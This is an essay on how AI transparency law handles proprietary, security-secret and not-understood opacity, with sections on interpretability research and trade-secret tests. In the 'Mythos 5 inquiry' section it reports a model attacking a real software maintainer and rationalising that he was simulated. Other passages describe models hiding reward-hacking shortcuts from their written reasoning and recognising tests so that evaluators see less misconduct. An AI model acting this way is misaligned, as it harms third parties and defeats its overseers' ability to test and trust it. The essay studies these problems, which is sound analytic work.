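# Proprietary, Secret and Not Understood: Three Kinds of Opacity in AI Transparency Rules

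## What are the three kinds of AI opacity, and how are they told apart?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who cannot find out something important about it, such as what data went into it, how often it makes mistakes or why it turned down a loan application. Transparency rules are the law's main response to opacity. Some require developers to publish documents about their systems, some entitle a person to an explanation of an automated decision, and some let outsiders inspect a system. How well these rules work depends on why the information is unavailable. A company may be withholding it from competitors. A company or a government may be withholding it from attackers. Or nobody may know it, including the engineers who built the system, in which case an order to publish cannot reveal it.

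The systems range from simple scoring tools, which turn a few facts about a person into a number such as a credit score, to the frontier language models behind chatbots. Most of them learn from training data, which is the text, images or records that a developer feeds in. This learning produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers describe a model's uses, tests and limits in a model card, which for a frontier model is a long document usually called a system card. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes one with each model it releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers capabilities, safeguards, honesty and users' wellbeing, among other topics. In an audit, someone examines a system and checks it against a standard. An auditor with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can also look at its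 weights and internal activity. Redaction means removing information from a document before publication, whether or not a note or a black bar marks the gap.

### Why commercial and state secrecy need separate classes

Many later writers start from a division Jenna Burrell made in a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Burrell distinguished deliberate secrecy by a corporation or a state, technical illiteracy (most people cannot read code), and the opacity that arises from machine learning itself when algorithms work at scale. According to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell wanted to match each form to the interventions, technical or not, that could prevent harm.

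The scheme needs two changes for a study of law. The first is to drop technical illiteracy, because the information exists and the reader only lacks the skill to understand it. A judge who cannot read code can appoint an expert. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman observes that judges and governments routinely turn to experts on complex questions, and concludes that this sort of complexity poses no new problem for law.

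The more important change separates corporate secrecy from state secrecy, which Burrell put in one class. Their legal positions are very different, even if they look alike to a person turned down by a bank or stopped by a border agency, since in both cases somebody knows the reason and will not give it. Courts and regulators have the power to make a company hand over training data it has hidden. Chesterman thinks a court order can deal with proprietary systems, and Rost adds mandatory disclosure, access for auditors and public-interest exceptions to trade-secret protection. State secrecy has weaker overseers. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a Congress with thin staffing and limited expertise, courts that largely defer to the executive, and behind them government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers.

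The justifications differ too. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, trace the case for trade secrecy, so far as it bears on disclosure rules, to innovation, because a firm that cannot stop rivals from copying its work may not invest. This interest is financial, so payment can satisfy it. They point out that when a government commissions a custom-built tool, the contract price already covers the research, and the argument for secrecy loses most of its force. Payment does not, however, make it safe to publish the design of a weapon. A statute that gives commercial and security interests the same exemption is therefore likely to allow companies too much secrecy or protect weapon designs too little.

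Separating commercial from state secrecy and leaving out illiteracy gives three kinds of opacity. Proprietary opacity means the developer knows the fact but withholds it to protect a commercial interest, often by claiming a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Security secrecy means someone knows the fact but withholds it because disclosure could harm national security, public safety or cybersecurity. It includes classified information, which state secrecy law governs, but also unclassified information, such as a vulnerability that a company keeps quiet about in its own software. Not-understood opacity means nobody knows the fact and no existing method reliably finds it, even with full access to the system. The standard example is the mechanisms a large model learns, because they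 emerge from training and no engineer designed them.

### Four questions

Sorting a fact into its kind takes four questions.

1. Does anyone know the fact?
2. If nobody does, could existing methods find it?
3. If somebody does, who withholds it, and on what ground?
4. Who has the power to release it?

In the question about knowledge, "anyone" includes contractors, data suppliers and government testers as well as the developer. If none of them knows a fact, the next question is whether existing methods could establish it. The three-way division leaves out unmeasured facts, which existing methods could establish but nobody has yet checked. Many facts about AI systems are of this kind.

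Chesterman uses Amazon's hiring tool as an example, as do Cofone and Strandburg. The company trained a program on ten years of data to screen job applicants' CVs, and the program marked women down. The programmers discovered this only after they had built the tool, and testing was enough to show it. Until then, the bias existed but no one had measured it. Between the discovery and a Reuters report in 2018, people at Amazon knew about the bias but the public did not.

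If a company has never measured something about its system, ordering it to disclose the figure achieves nothing, because it can truthfully reply that it has none. It has to be ordered to take the measurement. A company may even have reason not to measure, since no court can demand a figure that the company never produced. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure duties can have the opposite effect, by giving organisations an incentive to find out how their own systems behave.

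Developers can also claim that nobody understands a system when much about it can be known. Cofone and Strandburg would not take that claim at face value, because the decision-maker chose the algorithm and with it the degree of opacity, a more explainable model is often only slightly less accurate, and even an inscrutable model has objectives, training data and error rates that somebody can report. Developers cannot make the claim about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, since Rost judges that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it. For a frontier model, it is often true that nobody understands the mechanism, but nearly everything else about the model can be known.

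The stated reason for withholding information also needs checking, because the party that withholds it chooses which reason to give. New York City assigns pupils to schools with an algorithm that combines priority rules and random lottery numbers, and it does not tell parents how the process works. Cofone and Strandburg report that officials cite both trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. Fear of gaming is a common reason for secrecy, but it is hard to classify. It is a security matter if a terrorist could game airport screening, but if the person gaming the system would be a parent or a loan applicant, it is neither a security matter nor, strictly, a commercial one.

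Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. First, the criteria must be loose proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know. Second, the disclosure must concern traits that people can change. Third, changing them must be easy enough to be worthwhile. Fourth, the change must raise a person's score without raising their true eligibility. A lottery number that the city assigns fails the second condition because people can't change it.

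The party that knows a fact may not have the power to release it. A company can publish its own trade secrets, but if its staff learn something classified, it has to wait for the government to declassify it. Governments can also move a whole class of facts from public to secret. The Trump administration reportedly told the body that evaluates advanced AI systems for the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, which changes what the public can learn about the models but not the models themselves (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In the summer of 2026, the administration also finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

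### Eight facts about one chatbot

The questions apply to individual facts, and one product usually has facts of each kind. The table sorts eight facts about an imaginary chatbot that a company sells to both the public and government agencies.

| Fact | Who knows it, or could find it | Who withholds it, and why | Who can release it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which books and websites are in its training data | The developer | The developer, to keep an edge over rivals | The developer; a court or statute can compel it | Proprietary opacity |
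| A prompt that still gets past its safety filter | The developer | The developer, to prevent misuse | The developer | Security secrecy, unclassified |
| Its results on a classified weapons test | Government testers, perhaps a few of the developer's staff | The government, under secrecy law | The government | Security secrecy, classified |
| Its error rate for speakers of a particular dialect | Nobody yet; an ordinary test would show it | Nobody | Whoever runs the test | Unmeasured fact |
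| Why it gave one particular answer | Nobody; no reliable method exists | Nobody | Nobody | Not-understood opacity |
| Whether it lacks a dangerous ability that no test has yet brought out | Nobody; no reliable method exists | Nobody | Nobody | Not-understood opacity |
| Its weights | The developer | The developer, against both rivals and attackers | The developer, unless the state restricts release | Mixed: proprietary opacity and security secrecy |
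| Why it flagged one person to an intelligence agency | The agency knows the output; nobody knows the reason | The agency classifies the output | The government, for the output only | Mixed: security secrecy and not-understood opacity |

The classified weapons test is based on a real case. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that an October 2024 presidential memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI for safety in classified settings. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, has assessed the company's models for the risk of helping such weapons spread.

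The two then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. They tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts because the agency had to keep some of its knowledge classified and the company had to protect its users' data. In that preliminary test it caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The accuracy figure was made public while the knowledge behind it stayed secret. Users' privacy was another reason for withholding information, but it fits none of the three kinds of opacity, so a law on disclosure has to provide for it separately.

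A government can come to hold facts about a commercial product in other ways. An Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, relays an unnamed official's account of an exercise that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. The public now knows that the model found weaknesses. Details of those weaknesses would show a good deal about what the model can do, but the government presumably decides whether to release them.

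The dialect figure is the easiest of the eight to obtain. Someone collects questions from speakers of the dialect, puts them to the chatbot and counts the mistakes. The developer also has little excuse for hiding the result, since Cofone and Strandburg argue that developers can publish error rates by group without exposing trade secrets or making the system easier to game. If the developer runs the test and withholds the result, the figure becomes proprietary.

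It is much harder to find out why a chatbot gave a particular answer. A user can ask it, but the explanation will be post hoc, meaning that it is produced after the answer and may not match the real cause. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, distinguishes the opacity of a single decision from the opacity of a system's general rules, and argues that publishing the principles behind a model's training clarifies the rules but does little to explain the decision. A company can therefore be open about what it trained a chatbot to do and still be unable to explain a particular reply. Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but when a test does not find one, a better prompt might still have brought it out.

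Weights are a mixed case because two sound reasons for secrecy apply to the same file. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how governments that treat AI as infrastructure with military uses come to see the release of weights or training data as a security weakness, while in practice the same opacity gives companies a competitive advantage. One way to separate the two reasons is to ask whether each would justify secrecy without the other. If attackers could gain from a set of weights but rivals could not, the law should not force publication just because its trade-secret exception doesn't apply. If only rivals could gain, talk of national security is a cover for a commercial claim. Even if the weights were published, someone who downloaded them would have every number in the model without knowing why it gives the answers it does.

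The intelligence agency's chatbot is both secret and poorly understood. Deeks calls this a double black box, and Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) describe an outer box of traditional national-security secrecy with the inscrutable AI system inside. A court that opened the outer box would find a record of what the system recommended but no reliable account of why. The officials who acted on the recommendation would understand little more, since Deeks argues that even the people making the decisions cannot fully understand how they come about. Two separate remedies are therefore needed, declassification to remove the secrecy and better science to explain the system.

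### Rival divisions

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) divides opacity, from a lawyer's perspective, into proprietary, complex and natural, and gives each kind its own remedy. Courts can order the disclosure of proprietary systems, and experts can explain complex ones. Naturally opaque systems, such as those that use deep learning, call for new forms of explanation, for accepting that some decisions have none, or for keeping machines out of certain decisions. The classification does not cover state secrecy or facts that nobody has measured.

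Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who considers a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about the process that is relevant to knowing its result. Müller distinguishes three depths. Opacity is shallow when the people affected do not know what the system does, but the institution using it could find out. It is standard when the experts do not know either, and deep when the experts cannot possibly know.

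Müller's main example of deep opacity is a set of personal data that its owner believes to be anonymous. An analyst can say what a particular method reveals about the people in it, but nobody can say what future methods or combining it with other data will reveal. Researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in databases that their owners had thought safe to release. The three-way division doesn't account for the fact that what existing methods can find changes over time. A company that promises that nobody can trace its data to individuals is therefore also making a claim about methods that do not exist yet.

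"Cannot possibly know" is too strong, as Müller's own remedy shows. Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each respondent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. If a share *p* of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is *q* = *p*/2 + 1/4, so the analyst can work back to *p* = 2*q* − 1/2. When 40 per cent answer yes, the true figure is about 30 per cent, yet no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. This is a simple form of differential privacy, a technique that adds calculated noise to data to guarantee protection against future methods as well as present ones. The depth of the opacity therefore depends partly on the method of data collection, much as Cofone and Strandburg say that the choice of algorithm controls how inscrutable a scoring system is.

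Rost's scheme is the most elaborate, with six types of opacity grouped by whether disclosure resolves them. According to Rost, disclosure resolves proprietary opacity. It partially resolves complexity opacity, where the volume of material overwhelms a regulator, and regulatory opacity, where standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications out of public view. It does not resolve the other three. Epistemic opacity means that no method of verification fits the subject, since nobody can count an AI system's capabilities the way nuclear inspectors count centrifuges. Adversarial opacity arises when a model detects that it is under evaluation and changes its behaviour. Self-referential opacity arises when the company under scrutiny also writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results.

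Two of these types improve on the three-way division. Adversarial opacity shows that a method can return a clear answer and still be unreliable, because testing alters the thing being tested. Rost cites evidence that frontier models recognise safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and infers that even an evaluator with the weights and training logs may be unable to tell what a model will do in ordinary use. Self-referential opacity draws attention to who decides what to measure, and therefore to why some facts go unmeasured. The four questions already largely cover complexity opacity. Rost's example is the more than 1,250 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised. Its staff could review any one of them, but the total strains the agency's capacity, and whatever they do not check is unmeasured.

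Rost's account has two weak points. Rost says that proprietary opacity corresponds to Burrell's class of deliberate secrecy, but defines it by commercial or competitive motives, which excludes state secrecy. Rost also draws the line between what disclosure can and cannot cure at the point where the system or company under oversight starts to respond to that oversight. By that test disclosure should cure epistemic opacity, but Rost then says it does not.

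Rost drew the three types from a comparison of six governance arrangements, ranging from sentencing tools to frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments, and rated each arrangement on six dimensions, such as legitimacy and accountability. Rost acknowledges that all 36 ratings are one analyst's judgments and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. Rost also acknowledges that the sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

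Rost also says that finding an arrangement for highly capable AI whose opacity is proprietary and can be removed by disclosure would count against the theory. None of the frontier cases in the sample seem to fit that description as a whole, but some of the undisclosed facts within them do. For example, the list of books and websites used to train a frontier chatbot is an ordinary commercial secret, like the formula for a credit score, and a court order would reveal it.

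## What do developers not understand about their own models?

A model's weights determine exactly what it computes from any input. The developer has these weights but usually cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### From weights to an answer

In a simple scoring tool, the weights explain the result. An ordinary credit score is a sum, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *w* is the number of points that fact adds or subtracts. If an applicant falls 20 points short of the cut-off after losing 35 for missed payments, the missed payments are the reason, and anyone can check this with simple arithmetic.

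A language model also does arithmetic with its weights, but in many layers. It turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers, *h*, and every layer adds something to the list. Some parts of a layer bring in information from earlier tokens. Other parts, the neurons, each compute a single number from the list, the activation, and use it to scale a fixed set of numbers that they add back:

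*h* → *h* + *a*₁(*h*)*v*₁ + *a*₂(*h*)*v*₂ + …

Here *a*₁ is one neuron's activation and *v*₁ is the set of numbers it adds. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token and begins again. The formula looks like the one for the credit score, except that each activation depends on *h*, which already contains whatever the earlier layers added. A reader can't look up any term's value in advance, and even a mid-sized model has more than a million terms.

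Engineers choose a model's architecture, its training data and the measure of error, but the training procedure sets the weights. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, computes the error *L*, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it: *w* → *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, and later rounds of training favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The procedure keeps whatever weights lower the error and doesn't require a description of how they do so. According to Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, people may not even know which elements of the program come from human inputs, which follow logically from those inputs, and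 which the system learned from data.

A developer can rerun an answer and print every activation, so it can see the whole computation. But it lacks a much shorter account that still predicts what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. An example of such an account is that the model refused because it mistook a question about a novel for a request for medical advice. A developer who suspects that cause can reword the question and try again, but this only tests causes somebody has thought of.

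Müller adopts a definition of opacity that Humphreys wrote with computer simulations in mind. Humphreys called the condition epistemic opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) and defined it relative to a person and a time. The same loan decision can therefore be opaque to the applicant and clear to the bank, and a neuron that baffled researchers in 2023 may not baffle them in 2026. Humphreys used a stronger term, essentially opaque, for processes that a person could never fully know, given the kind of being that person is.

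Wood and Rebera similarly distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, which a competent person could understand if they were smaller or new versions replaced them less quickly, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no human is in a position to understand. They put virtually all systems that learn from large datasets in both classes. But one of their grounds for opacity in principle is that the mathematics behind a system may not be known yet, which could change. Nobody has shown that language models are essentially opaque to people. The evidence supports the weaker claim that no existing method reliably finds the reason for a model's answer. Any statement of this claim should include a date, because the methods improved a good deal in 2025 and 2026.

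### How much can researchers read inside a model?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal parts do. For years, its main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the first model's activity into cleaner units, called features.

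In circuit tracing work published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers used features to build a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew a graph of which features influenced which on a single prompt, then checked it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

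That explains a real answer, but the method's coverage was modest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The substitute model matched the real model's output only about half the time, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to work through.

Since then, several groups have gone back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the specially trained features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. The boldest claim came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations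 as separate "poles" and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

On this account, the earlier researchers misread their evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new view that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Other neurons look arbitrary because what they detect grows outwards from a starting point. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which the sequence "iy" no longer appears. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis from preliminary audits, and warns that the percentages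 depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a neuron that responds to Colorado will seldom fire on a random page. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated meanings.

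Shone and Dunlap (2026), in research from Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a compatible result by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that activates for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

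If these results hold up, what a given neuron does is in most cases unmeasured rather than not understood, because an agent could establish it if somebody paid for the run.

Even if most of a model's neurons can be explained, it may not be possible to explain an answer, because each answer involves so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to stop its error rising by more than 2.9 per cent, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. Across 23 open models, the larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. If 3 per cent of those 286,000 resisted explanation, in line with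 Cammarata's estimate for a different model, more than 8,000 neurons that nobody understands would affect every token, and a reply may run to hundreds of tokens. The same post reports that the sparsity in Goodfire's test partly reflects a component that the test left untouched. Its author had not yet checked the 90 per cent figure.

Developers may also be unable to use an internal adjustment's label to predict its effect at a different strength or in combination with another adjustment. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single adjustment that pushed a model towards four different tasks depending on the adjustment's strength. Two other adjustments each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated one.

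According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's may differ so much because they measure different things. A researcher can know what most of a model's parts do without knowing how they jointly produce a behaviour. The neuron studies also used open models, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the laboratories' unpublished architectures. The post expects at least some to carry over.

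The laboratories' own interpretability teams have scaled back their goals, or at least changed them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. These changes in priorities do not prove that full understanding cannot be achieved, but they make it hard to believe that either company already has it.

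### Does a model's written reasoning give its real reasons?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text even when they hide it from users. If the text accurately described how the model reached its answer, it would be an easy substitute for interpretability. But it may be inaccurate, just as post hoc explanations may be, even though it comes before the answer.

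Circuit tracing has shown that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Researchers can measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out the real cause of its answer only if they know that cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with one that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and metadata that gave it away. If a model switched to the hinted answer,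 the hint was very probably the reason, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Researchers trained models in settings where a planted shortcut earned a reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Further training on hard problems made their stated reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains levelled off well short of full disclosure.

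A model could often answer the questions without writing anything down. On a long task, a model may be unable to do the work without writing out its steps, and the text should then reveal more. This is the best argument for continuing to read the written reasoning, but newer models weaken the argument. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

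### The Mythos 5 inquiry

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access and some safety filters turned off. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, says that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

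Few cases of model misconduct have been investigated so thoroughly. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) worked for the institute with the full transcripts and the complete written reasoning, and shared findings with Anthropic throughout. They started from a progress summary that the model had written just before the attack, as models do on long tasks when they run out of room for the full record. They removed the summary's misleading references to simulation and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with another program supplying made-up responses in place of the internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the models direct questions about the situation.

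The replays, and a wider set of tests that followed them, established a good deal:

- Clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did. After about four, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 in place, it carried on with the attack in every run.
- An explicit instruction not to attack, added to the 16 clarifications, cut this to 3 runs in 25. The model therefore responded much more to an order than to evidence that it would hurt someone.
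- When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 12 per cent of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026.
- Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, on direct questioning, that it would harm real people. The gap was clear in only two of the five when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.
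- In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The remaining five models ranged from none to 7 per cent.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached conclusions because they would let it finish the task. They argue that lack of ability cannot explain it, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments. The term fits the pattern well but does not identify a mechanism. The written reasoning and the answers to questions both come from the model being investigated, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. Nobody established whether the belief that the maintainer was simulated led to the attack or whether some other process produced both. In many runs where models attacked,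 they wrote nothing about real-world harm.

The inquiry also did not establish how Mythos 5 came to behave this way. The researchers suspect that training rewarded convenient conclusions because they helped the model complete tasks, but they had no detailed information about the training. This gap differs from the one about mechanism because Anthropic knows how it trained the model, and so has part of the information the institute lacked. The rest seems to be unmeasured. A developer could investigate it, though at some expense, by training comparable models with and without the suspected incentive and comparing their behaviour. Explaining why the model did not act on the judgement it gave when questioned may require both the training records and better interpretability.

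Later Claude models attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct.

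### When a model recognises a test

A test of ability asks what a model can do. A test of conduct has to establish what it will do, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, and for that the model has to behave as it would outside the test. Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, and that it misbehaves at a rate *m*₁ when it recognises a test and *m*₀ when it does not. The testers then observe

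*r* *m*₁ + (1 − *r*) *m*₀,

although what they mostly want to know is *m*₀. Take a model that never misbehaves in a test it has recognised but does so in 20 per cent of other cases. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, the testers will see misconduct in 1 per cent of runs. If it mistakes only 5 per cent of real work for a test, its users will see 19 per cent. More runs of the same test would not help, since they would only measure the 1 per cent more precisely.

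Recognising a test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools' responses were fabricated in 89 per cent of the institute's new scenarios, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such misconduct seriously. The suspicion can be mistaken, as Mythos 5 had made the same claim about a real person, and OpenAI has found models voicing it in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real use.

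*r* itself is hard to measure. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45 per cent. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may already have had the information without writing it down. Given what Chen, Benton and colleagues found about hints, the absence of something from the written reasoning is poor evidence that the model did not detect it. The same difficulty limits reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four frontier models sabotaging safety research when they worked as coding assistants, but this is reassuring only about those models in those tests.

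One way around the problem is to look for recognition in the activations instead of the text, and Lindsey says one of the Anthropic team's current aims is to monitor misconduct that models do not put into words. The tools still work better for some tasks than others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in modified models, but were usually less effective for detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who assumed it was gone because the model failed to answer would have been wrong.

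## When may a company withhold facts about its AI as trade secrets?

A company can withhold any fact about its AI that no statute, contract or court order requires it to reveal, whether or not the fact is a trade secret. Trade-secret status lets the company sue someone who steals the information, but it offers weaker protection against a law that requires disclosure. The legislature may have exempted trade secrets from such a law, or the company may be able to argue that the state is taking its property and must pay for it.

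### The legal test, applied to AI

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies bring trade-secret cases in federal court. It covers almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets these conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it.
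- Those people could not readily find it out by proper means, which include reverse engineering and independent discovery.

The European Union's Directive 2016/943 has nearly the same elements. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of a body of information, so a secret combination of facts can qualify even if each fact is public.

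A frontier model's weights usually pass this test easily. They are expensive to produce, a rival could use them immediately, and using the public product doesn't reveal them. Source code passes too, except for anything the company took from public libraries. Publication ends the protection. The AI company xAI put the weights of its Grok-1 model online in 2024, so it can no longer claim them as a trade secret, but it did not release the training data and can still try to protect that.

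Lists of training data are a harder case. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. Its evidence of reasonable measures looks strong. Employees sign confidentiality terms and can open only the datasets they need, only while they need them, and the company stages mock security breaches. Whether the information has value as a secret depends on how detailed it is. A full list of sources, with the proportions of each, would show a rival what to acquire, but knowing only that a model was trained on public web pages would not. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" than for abstract descriptions, which reveal less.

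Some test results qualify as trade secrets more easily than others. A record of failed training methods could save a rival months of work, and US courts have accepted that such negative knowledge can be a trade secret. A released chatbot's error rate for speakers of a particular dialect is a much weaker candidate, because any user could measure it.

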